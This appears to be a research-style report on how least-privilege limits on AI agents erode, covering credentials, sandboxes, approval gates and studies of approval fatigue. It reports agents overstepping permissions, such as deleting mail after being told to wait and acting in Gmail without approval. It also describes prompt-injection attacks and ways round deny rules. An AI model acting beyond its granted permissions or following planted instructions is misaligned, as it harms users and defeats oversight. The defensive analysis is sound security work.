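# How least-privilege limits on AI agents erode when they get in the way of work

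## Least privilege and the formal limits on an AI agent

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task needs. Engineers wrote it down in the 1970s for shared computers, and companies now apply it to AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files, send messages or call other services. Companies mostly limit agents in three ways. Scoped credentials give access to only certain resources, sandboxes isolate the agent from the rest of a machine or network, and approval gates hold an action until someone allows it. Each of these limits slows the work down, and the people who set them are often the ones waiting for the work to finish.

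Governments treat AI agents' access as a distinct security problem. On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, released joint guidance on adopting agents with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The risks listed in CISA's announcement include privilege escalation, in which a program ends up with more access than anyone meant to give it.

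### How a request becomes an action

A language model produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, ordinary code carries out the request, and the result returns to the conversation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a language model combined with non-AI components that call and execute external tools. Anyone who wants to stop an action has to do it in those non-AI components.

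Take a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox of several thousand messages. One deletion passes through these steps:

1. The program around the model sends it the user's message and a list of tools, such as search, label, archive, delete and send. Whoever builds the agent can stop all deletions here by leaving the delete tool off the list.
2. The model replies with a request to run the delete tool on forty named messages. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet.
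3. The program checks the request against its rules. It can refuse the request, run it, or hold it until a person answers.
4. The program runs the tool's code. If that code runs inside a sandbox, the operating system can block it from files and network addresses outside the boundary.
5. The code contacts the mail service and presents a credential. The mail service can refuse if the credential does not cover deletion.
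6. The outcome goes back to the model as text, and the model either requests another tool or finishes.

A long tidy-up repeats this loop many times, and the developer does not always control every step. Anthropic runs the code for some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the call only after it has finished.

Step 3 involves six checks in the toolkit Anthropic offers to developers who build on Claude Code, its coding agent. Each call first goes through hooks, which are small scripts the developer writes. The program then checks the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's mode and the allow rules, in that order. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without asking. If none of these settles the call, it reaches the last check, a function the developer can use to ask a person whether to allow the call.

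A deny rule blocks a call in any mode. But the system asks the person last, and an approval at the fourth or fifth check ends the process before that point. Anthropic warns developers that any safeguards they placed in the final function are then "silently bypassed". Bypass mode, in which an agent runs without approval requests, takes effect at the fourth check and approves nearly every call that gets that far, with a few exceptions such as calls that match an explicit ask rule.

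Most of these checks are examples of deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code gives the same answer for the same input and does not rely on a model's judgment.

### The principles of 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles the tutorial lists for protecting information on shared machines. The main reason given is to limit damage, since an accident or error can only do what the program's privileges allow. The principle also helps investigators, because when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs that could have been responsible and need auditing.

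Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it. The reason is that users run into a refusal and complain when a designer forgets to permit something, but when a designer forgets to forbid something, everything appears to work and the hole can stay open for years. An inbox agent has this flaw if its list of forbidden actions includes "delete" but not "empty trash". Anthropic notes a real example in Claude Code, where a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which publish code to a shared repository, does not catch the same command with an option inserted between "git" and "push".

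The principle of psychological acceptability calls for protection that people can easily apply correctly as a matter of routine. Smith (2012) summarises it as a requirement that controls match users' own idea of what needs protecting, because people misuse controls that make no sense to them. Later readers drew a stronger conclusion. *Protection of Information*, a set of online reading notes, restates the principle as a prediction that users will find a way around a mechanism that is too inconvenient. The 1975 principle concerned ease of use and error, so this prediction is partly a later interpretation, but it is the version relevant to AI agents.

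Smith also checked how the principles had fared, and least privilege has done well. It is why Unix and Windows make users switch on administrator rights for a single task instead of holding them all day, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed students the original journal page in a computer security course. Psychological acceptability, in Smith's judgment, is "honored more in breach than observance" and often loses out to cost. So the profession kept the rule about restricting access but largely neglected the rule about making restrictions bearable. The same imbalance applies to agents, which make many more requests in an hour than a person at a keyboard would.

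### Three limits on one inbox

A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions divides the available controls into two kinds. Credentials and sandboxes determine what the agent can access, and approval gates determine when it must ask for permission.

A scoped credential is a key or token that works only for named resources and actions, and often only for a limited time. For the inbox, it might be a token that lets its holder read, label and archive mail in one account until midnight. If the agent requests a deletion, the mail service refuses, whatever the model's reasons. The idea is decades older than AI agents. The 1975 glossary defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to access an object. Microsoft advises companies to give each agent a minimal everyday role, with extra rights that last for only one workflow. It also advises them to have every downstream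 service check the agent's rights again on each call.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that blocks an agent from files, networks or systems outside it. Suppose the inbox agent downloads attachments to sort them. A sandbox can confine it to one folder and the mail server's address, so a script it writes cannot open the user's tax records or upload a contract elsewhere. The permission rules in step 3 do not provide the same protection. The University of Vermont tells Claude Code users that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. In an example from Anthropic, a rule against reading a file does not stop a Python script that opens the file itself, but a sandbox does.

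An approval gate is a point at which an agent's action waits until a person or a model allows it. For example, the agent shows the user forty messages it proposes to delete, and the user says yes or no. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this a "prescript", a rule that makes room for human judgment before access goes ahead. In the manual mode that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file, runs a shell command or goes online, with some exceptions. Auto mode replaces the person with a model reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. This reviewer can make kinds of mistakes that a fixed rule cannot. The key measure is its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

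None of the three would be enough to protect the inbox. The mail service accepts a valid token and archives whatever the agent names, including a letter from the user's lawyer. A sandbox that filters by network address allows all traffic to the mail server, whether the agent is labelling a message or deleting it. Only the approval gate can stop the agent from archiving the lawyer's letter, and the user has to read the list for that to work.

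### Ability, permission and intention

People often confuse what an agent can do, what it may do and what its user wanted. An agent's ability covers every action that would succeed if the model requested it, given its tools, credentials and environment. Permission is what someone with authority has granted, whether on a settings page or in words. Intention is what the user hoped to get from the task.

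Suppose the user connected the mailbox with a full-access token because that was the quickest option on the screen. The agent can now delete everything and send mail in the user's name. The user has told it that it may archive newsletters, and wants an inbox where things are easy to find. Deleting old receipts would be overreach, which means an action the agent is technically able to take but its user did not authorise. If the agent archives a newsletter that contains a plane ticket, it stays within its permission and no access control would block it, but it still defeats the user's purpose.

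Formal limits block actions that an agent is able to take but has not been permitted to take. They do much less to prevent permitted actions that the user did not intend, because a rule written in advance cannot cover everything a user has in mind. Michael and Roesner draw a similar distinction between permissions, which a system can enforce, and "intent alignment", the aim that an agent should follow its user's goals, and they point out that the two can conflict. A customer service agent deals with thousands of people who want different things, and its owner cannot let any one customer's wishes decide what it has access to.

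### Why "ask me first" is not an enforced limit

Many users restrict an agent with a written instruction, such as "ask me before you delete anything." This states what the agent is permitted to do but does not change what it is able to do. The instruction enters at step 1, as part of the text that the model reads, and it can influence the request that the model emits at step 2, but the code that runs the request does not check it. Anthropic says explicitly that written instructions to Claude Code shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. If the model misreads the instruction or loses track of it late in a long session, and no other limit blocks the deletion, the deletion goes through. This happened in February 2026, when an agent deleted a user's mail after being told to wait.

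Email poses a further difficulty because other people write it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. The article gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. The model processes both the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's line as text from which to predict what comes next. An instruction in a stranger's email can compete in the same way with the user's instruction to "ask me first".

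Developers make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to rank instructions above anything that arrives as data, and by marking outside content so that the model can tell it apart. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder but doubts that they will ever stop them entirely, so he wants deterministic safeguards outside the model. He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is sound security advice, but it greatly limits the inbox agent. Strangers have no right to delete the user's mail, so an agent that reads their messages should not have that right either, and could only propose a tidy-up for the user to carry out.

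Microsoft likewise lists relying on prompts instead of hard authorisation boundaries as a common mistake among companies that deploy agents. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that follows them runs into fewer refusals, but they cannot restrict an agent that does not follow them.

### What erosion means

A limit erodes when it still formally exists but people widen it, skip it or approve requests without reading them. Usually someone authorized to change the setting changes it or stops paying attention to it, so a limit can erode without a break-in.

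Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions widen. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role because that is quick and the job looks harmless. Then the job grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, which requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended. Similarly, temporary access with no expiry date becomes a standing permission, which stays in force across tasks until someone revokes it. A token issued for one evening's mailbox cleanup, for example, can still open the mailbox months later.

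Users can skip future approval checks by choosing a different answer to a prompt. When Claude Code asks to run a command, it often offers "Yes, and don't ask again" beside the plain yes, and for shell commands it saves that choice as an allow rule for future sessions in the same project. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, and they urged scepticism towards any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. A check can also fail to happen without the user choosing to skip it. In mid-2026 Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's email permission to "Needs approval" and saw it create a draft without asking. A draft does little harm, but the setting still indicated that approval was required.

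Approving requests without reading them is the hardest kind of erosion to detect from outside, because the record shows an approval whether or not anyone read the request. The usual cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on privacy controls in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much access.

A limit erodes when an agent's access grows beyond what its task needs and nobody has decided that it should. A user who watches an agent archive newsletters correctly for a month, and then lets it archive them without asking, has not eroded the limit, because fitting the permission to the task is what least privilege requires. Some limits are more exposed to erosion than others. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that a mechanism which users can deliberately bypass may be very good at preventing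 mistakes but has "little value in providing protection". An approval gate that its user can switch off from a menu is a mechanism of this kind. A token that the mail service itself checks does provide protection, at least until someone issues a wider one.

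## How scoped credentials and sandboxes are set, and why they end up too wide

People usually set an agent's limits before the work starts, so they have to guess what the work will need. A limit that is too narrow stops the agent partway, while one that is too wide tends to go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of access rules in general.

### Issuing a scoped credential

Many agents that work on a person's mail, calendar or files get access through OAuth, an open standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. When a user connects Gmail, the agent's app sends the user to Google's login page with a list of scopes, or permissions, that the developer chose in advance. If the user agrees, Google issues a temporary access token, which the app attaches to later requests. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the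 services people connect to ChatGPT and Claude, the user approves a predefined set of permissions once, and later tool calls go ahead without asking. The user may not have a particular task in mind when giving that approval.

A scope is a named bundle of operations, and the service that holds the data decides what goes into each bundle. Gmail has 79 operations and 10 scopes, while Slack has 247 operations and 84 scopes. A developer can't use the token to restrict an agent further than the narrowest suitable scope does. For example, Slack's standard permission to send a message typically lets an agent message anyone in the workspace.

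Scopes could be more precise. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to one another, defines a scope as four lists: permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and combinations of actions that the agent may not perform together. The owner of an inbox agent could then let it read mail or post to a website, but not both. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that both scopes permit, and it inherits every ban from either. Agents further down the chain can therefore add restrictions but not remove them.

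Access tokens commonly last about an hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. But many apps also hold a refresh token, a second credential that fetches new access tokens without asking the user again, so a grant can last for months. MiniScope, a research system that Zhu and colleagues built, ties permissions to a conversation instead. Permissions that the user grants during a session expire when it ends, unless the user picks "Always allow". *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the access that agents keep after using it, distinguishes checking each call from keeping least privilege over a grant's lifetime. A service can correctly check every call against a grant that someone should already have withdrawn.

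When a request arrives, the service compares the scopes recorded in the token with the one the operation requires. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent may read data and run analyses but has no scope for exporting, so the server would answer an export request with an error. Some agent software doesn't make this kind of check itself. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that the defaults of common frameworks treat giving an agent a tool as authorising what the agent does with it.

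A user revokes access by deleting the grant at the service or in the agent's settings, which makes later calls fail, but some products make this hard. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, the app offered no way to take the permission back. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were changing operating system settings, where available, and uninstalling the app.

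### Configuring a sandbox

Whoever sets up a sandbox, usually a developer or administrator, lists the folders the agent's code may read or write, the network addresses it may contact, and the passwords and keys it may load. The operating system or a container then blocks everything else. The list normally applies until someone edits it.

Many agent tools run without such a list. The most widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs that supply tools through it are called MCP servers. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them run on the user's own machine with the agent's full operating system privileges. A faulty or malicious server can read private keys or send files elsewhere. The paper gives the example of a Google Maps server whose code looks harmless but assembles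 a network address from character codes and contacts it instead of Google's.

Suppose a developer sets up an agent to write software documentation and allows only what the task seems to need, which is reading the source folder, writing to an output folder and visiting one website. Halfway through, the agent needs a library's manual from a different site. The sandbox blocks the request, and the developer has to add the address and run the task again. A week later the team adds a tool that files bug reports, which needs another address and its own key. The sandbox can't distinguish a library's manual from an attacker's server if neither address is on the list, so someone who understands the task has to approve each addition. Allowing all outgoing traffic removes the need for these approvals, and that is one way a sandbox ends up too wide.

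AgentBound reduces the work of writing permission lists. It borrows from Android, where apps declare the permissions they need. Each MCP server gets a manifest file listing the files, networks or secrets it uses, and an enforcement engine blocks anything else. The team generated manifests automatically from the source code of the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Those who replied confirmed that the format covered every capability their servers needed, and judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. In tests with several malicious servers, the engine blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

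The sandbox adds little overhead, but someone who knew the server still had to correct roughly one manifest in five. A manifest also covers everything a server might do for any user, so it still allows more than a single task needs.

### Measuring excess privilege

Excess privilege is the share of granted permissions that a task does not use. If an agent has G permissions and its task uses U of them, the excess is (G − U) / G.

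An agent might need 100 different permissions across all its work but only 4 for any one task. If it holds one standing grant that covers everything, 96% of its permissions are unused during each task. Issuing credentials for each task removes this excess, but someone or something has to work out the right 4 permissions every time, and 50 tasks a week would require 50 grants instead of one. A company could also sort the work into five roles with 20 permissions each and issue a new credential only when the type of work changes, but 80% of the permissions would still be unused during each task.

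Companies tend to give agents standing credentials. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes the typical arrangement as a fixed set of credentials, issued when the company configures the agent, that covers every tool the role might need. Noyan argues for narrower grants because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons.

Consumer products also request too much access, though to a lesser degree. Zhu and colleagues looked at nine connectors, the built-in links from ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. For six of them, the requested scopes allowed more operations than the smallest set of scopes that would support all the connector's tools.

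| Connector | Operations allowed by the requested scopes | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although the product described them as read-only. The figures date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the scopes since. The figures also understate the excess for any one task, because they compare the permissions with everything the connector can do. A user who asks for a summary of one email needs far fewer than 32 operations.

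Add-ons also give agents excess privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 real "skills" (packages of instructions and code that users add to agents) and confirmed that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, could take actions beyond the user's current task.

The measure counts every permission equally, so an unused permission to read a calendar adds as much to the 96% as an unused permission to transfer money. A security team would want to weight permissions by the harm they could do.

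### Computing a narrower grant

Software might work out the right 4 permissions for every task if people will not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which software could narrow access: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which arguments the agent may pass to it (details supplied with a tool call, such as the recipient of an email), how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits. MiniScope, AC4A and Progent work at different levels.

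MiniScope picks the smallest set of existing OAuth scopes. The agent first submits a plan that lists the operations it expects to call. For each operation, MiniScope knows from the service's public documentation which scopes would permit it. It then solves an integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each scope s gets a variable x(s), equal to 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if not, and the solver looks for the choice that will

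minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

An optimiser is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Suppose a task needs two operations. Scope A covers 10 operations, including the first one the task needs. Scope B covers 12, including both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately gives A and B, whose sizes add up to 22. The solver minimises this total, so it chooses B alone, with a size of 12.

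Zhu and colleagues tested this on synthetic requests for ten real applications. The solver and its checks added 1–6% to running time. When the researchers gave language models the same job, three proprietary models from 2025 found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and two open models found it 20–34% of the time. The paper shows that the solver finds narrow grants quickly, but it reports no attack success rate or task completion rate.

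The smallest set of scopes can still be wide. MiniScope's grants allowed about 30 operations on average, because the services bundle operations. A task that calls three operations under such a grant leaves 90% of the allowed operations unused. There may also be no single smallest set. One option might let the agent read all of a user's files and another let it edit a few, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such choices with its cost formula and does not discuss whether the answer is unique. Counting operations is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it ignores what the user would mind losing.

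*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) divides access by resource instead. An application describes its data as a tree of resource types, such as year, month and day for a calendar. A permission, such as "read January 2026", pairs an action with a place in the tree. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application returns the permissions the call requires, and AC4A refuses the call unless the user's grants cover all of them. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of the page they have no permission to see.

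How precisely AC4A checks permissions depends on the application's developer. Suppose an agent reads a calendar from 1 January to 15 February 2026, which is 46 days. The developer can require permission for exactly those days or round up to two whole months. Rounding up grants access to 59 days, 22% of which the agent doesn't need. If the developer's function understates what a call reads, AC4A cannot detect this. Sharma and Grossman tested the system with two case studies, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, which show that it works but give no success rates.

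*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which arguments an agent can pass to its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow the agent to send a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". Ordinary code checks every call against the list, blocks any call that matches no rule, and tells the agent why so that it can try another way. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside.

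Shi and colleagues ran Progent on two benchmarks of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. They report that task completion held up on both. These runs assumed a careless user who approved every request to widen the policy. But the AgentDojo setup allowed the agent to use all non-sensitive read-only tools whatever the task, so by design it still had some access it didn't need.

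The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the attacks fooled easily. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent cut that to 0.5%. As models get better at resisting the benchmark's attacks, a low attack success rate becomes weaker evidence about the permissions around them.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the permissions directly. It generated 10,471 test calls for the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, some needed for the tasks and many not, and checked whether each defence would allow them. It weighted the unneeded calls by harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for something irreversible that affects money or other people. A simple list of permitted tool names let through 36% of the weighted unneeded calls. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies, Progent let through 10% and AC4A 11%.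 Rules written with full knowledge of each task's correct solution let through 0.2%.

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, but agents completed far fewer tasks with AC4A. They completed 87.6% of the tasks both with and without Progent. With AC4A, completion fell from 85.6% to 50.5%, and a user whose agent fails at about half its tasks has a strong reason to switch the limit off. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the policies, completion dropped to 82.5% with Progent and 39.2% with AC4A.

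These results should be read with some caution because AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that marked calls as needed or unneeded, and the rest came from Ajar's rules. The margins of error for Progent and AC4A also overlap. But the gap in task completion is too large for these problems to explain. The low score for AC4A did not come from a rival, since Reshabh Sharma is an author of both the AC4A paper and the paper that reports the score.

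### Twenty-one proposals and five products

In a July 2026 review, Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions, including MiniScope, AC4A and Progent. They looked for three qualities. Twelve proposals kept the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven expressed permissions in a formal system with exact meanings, and twelve used deterministic enforcement. By their assessment, none fully achieved all three.

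The review's lists do not quite fit that conclusion. One proposal, FORGE, appears under all three headings, yet the review names AC4A and another system, PRUDENTIA, as the closest to combining them. The finding therefore probably depends on how strictly one reads "fully". The individual systems still show the trade-off. AC4A accepts plain language, but the review found no concrete formal system behind its permissions. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and deterministic checks but relies on asking the user.

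Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions after first granting them, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. None has a mathematical proof that the code enforcing its permissions is correct.

Michael and Roesner then tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's Codex. Despite the trouble with Cowork, the products let users change permissions more readily than most of the research systems did. Otherwise they tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. As an alternative to user approval, Codex offered review by a model, but this was off by default and users could switch it on only for all tools in a session at once. In agent mode, where ChatGPT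 controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and the agent took actions in Gmail without asking, including ones that would have required approval in chat mode.

### Needs that appear during the task

Narrow permissions are hard to set for a general-purpose agent because its needs depend on what it finds. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its developer can list what it requires. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Before the agent opens the email, the only permission anyone can justify is to search for it. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack. The agent now needs to read the inbox, look up a Slack name and send a message, none of which the user's request mentioned.

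Even when it is obvious which tool an agent will need, the right arguments may not be known in advance. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks an agent to adjust the rent payment after reading a landlord's notice, which raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. Ajar tested whether each defence would allow the correct payment and three wrong ones, including payments of 0 and 0.01. Progent allowed all four, as did AC4A when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policy. When Haiku 4.5 wrote the policy, AC4A refused all four. AC4A's policy is written before the agent opens the notice, so it could not have contained the new rent.

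One option is to grant permissions as they are needed. MCP's guidance recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary. Similarly, in Progent, a language model proposes a new policy as the agent learns more. The system applies the new policy automatically if it only removes permissions, but a person must approve it if it would allow any call the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements about the rules, determines which case applies, so text planted by an attacker cannot widen the policy unnoticed.

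Updating the policy during the task helps. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed, compared with 1.0% when the system updated it and approved every expansion. Ajar found that with updates, the share of unneeded calls that Progent allowed, weighted by harm, fell from 16% to 10%, while it still allowed about 90% of necessary calls. Most of the gain comes from narrowing permissions. For example, once the agent has learned that the user's Slack name is "alice", it no longer needs permission to message anyone else.

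The updates also sometimes narrowed the policy too far. Ajar found 16 legitimate calls that Progent allowed at one stage of a task but refused at a later one.

Widening a policy is harder than narrowing it, because the solver can prove that a policy has become wider but cannot determine whether the task justifies the change. In the example of Alice's email, the legitimate request to post on Slack reaches the agent as text in a message, and so would a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warned that hostile text in a tool's output might lead Progent's update process to loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's May 2026 version prevents this from happening silently, but someone still has to judge the request.

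Progent can automatically refuse every expansion of the policy. This is its safest automatic setting, but it stops the agent from doing what Alice's email asks. Progent can also approve every expansion automatically, which lets some attacks through. No attacks succeeded when a careful human reviewed the first policy and every expansion. AC4A offers a similar range, up to a setting called YOLO, in which the system grants itself any missing permission and tries again. Sharma and Grossman describe this setting as insecure because it only adds a log.

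How much work this leaves for the user depends on the system. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, but those tasks are short, with reference solutions of under twenty calls. An agent that works for a day will run into more unexpected situations. MiniScope asks the user whenever a plan needs a new scope. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, 18% to 60% of them needed a confirmation, depending on the user's habits.

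They also simulated a user who answered every prompt with "Always allow". That user had to confirm only the first few requests. After that, the agent kept every permission it had asked for in all future sessions, so a system that started with no access still produced another standing grant.

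## Why frequent approval requests stop working as a check

Progent stopped every attack in its tests only when a careful person reviewed each request to widen its policy. People who use coding agents at work see far more requests than that reviewer did, and they approve nearly all of them. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval.

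Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence for it.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, such as running a project's tests or listing a folder. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. A reviewer who reads every word and refuses only the dangerous requests will approve 99% of them, just one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without looking.

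More generally, let p be the share of requests that deserve refusal and q the share of those that the reviewer actually refuses. If the reviewer refuses nothing else, then

approval rate = 1 − p × q

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be catching every request that should be refused, if those make up 3% of the total, or only 15% of them, if they make up 20%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what share of requests should be refused, and a log of clicks doesn't record that.

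Dangerous requests seem rare. For its March evaluation, Anthropic drew 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code but had only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It said the second set was small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone has to capture and label it. Anthropic collected the two sets differently, so their sizes don't give a rate, but they fit the view that a user can go a long time without seeing a request worth refusing.

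The value of p also depends on the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers might differ more or less than these, but some approvals that look careless to one person will look reasonable to another.

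Anthropic doesn't explain in either post why the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%. Users may have paid less attention, or newer models may have made fewer unreasonable requests. Saved allow rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove routine requests and leave users only the unusual ones.

### Plans, code and commands

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they don't simply approve whatever Claude Code shows them. But a plan also gives them more to object to, because it describes the work in terms they care about and can be wrong in ways unrelated to safety. Someone who rejects a plan because it rewrites too much of a program has used good judgment without catching any danger. The gap therefore reflects both how closely people look and how often they find something they dislike.

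Developers' accounts suggest that the second matters a good deal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

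In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, but 61% of them still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How carefully developers reviewed code was therefore almost no indication of how carefully they reviewed commands. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code that the developer reads afterwards.

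Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more requests. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets without close review.

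Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and let them choose several answers. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of using an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

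In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, skimming routine requests is a sensible way to divide attention, because they could still catch most of the dangers. A study could test this by showing an alarming request to people who don't expect one.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They answered permission requests while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic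 gave the same commands to auto mode's model reviewer.

The human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the model reviewer stopped 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reported that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the model allowed. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
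|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught what the model missed, stopping only 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone. People who saw only the requests that a model had already passed might read them more carefully, or they might trust the model and read less carefully. The study doesn't test either arrangement.

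The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic had described among its users in May. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Testers who click quickly would get through more requests, so part of the decline could reflect a larger share of fast clickers late in sessions rather than fatigue.

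Fatigue can't be the main reason that people missed the commands, because roughly five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they saw it early, before they had answered 50 requests.

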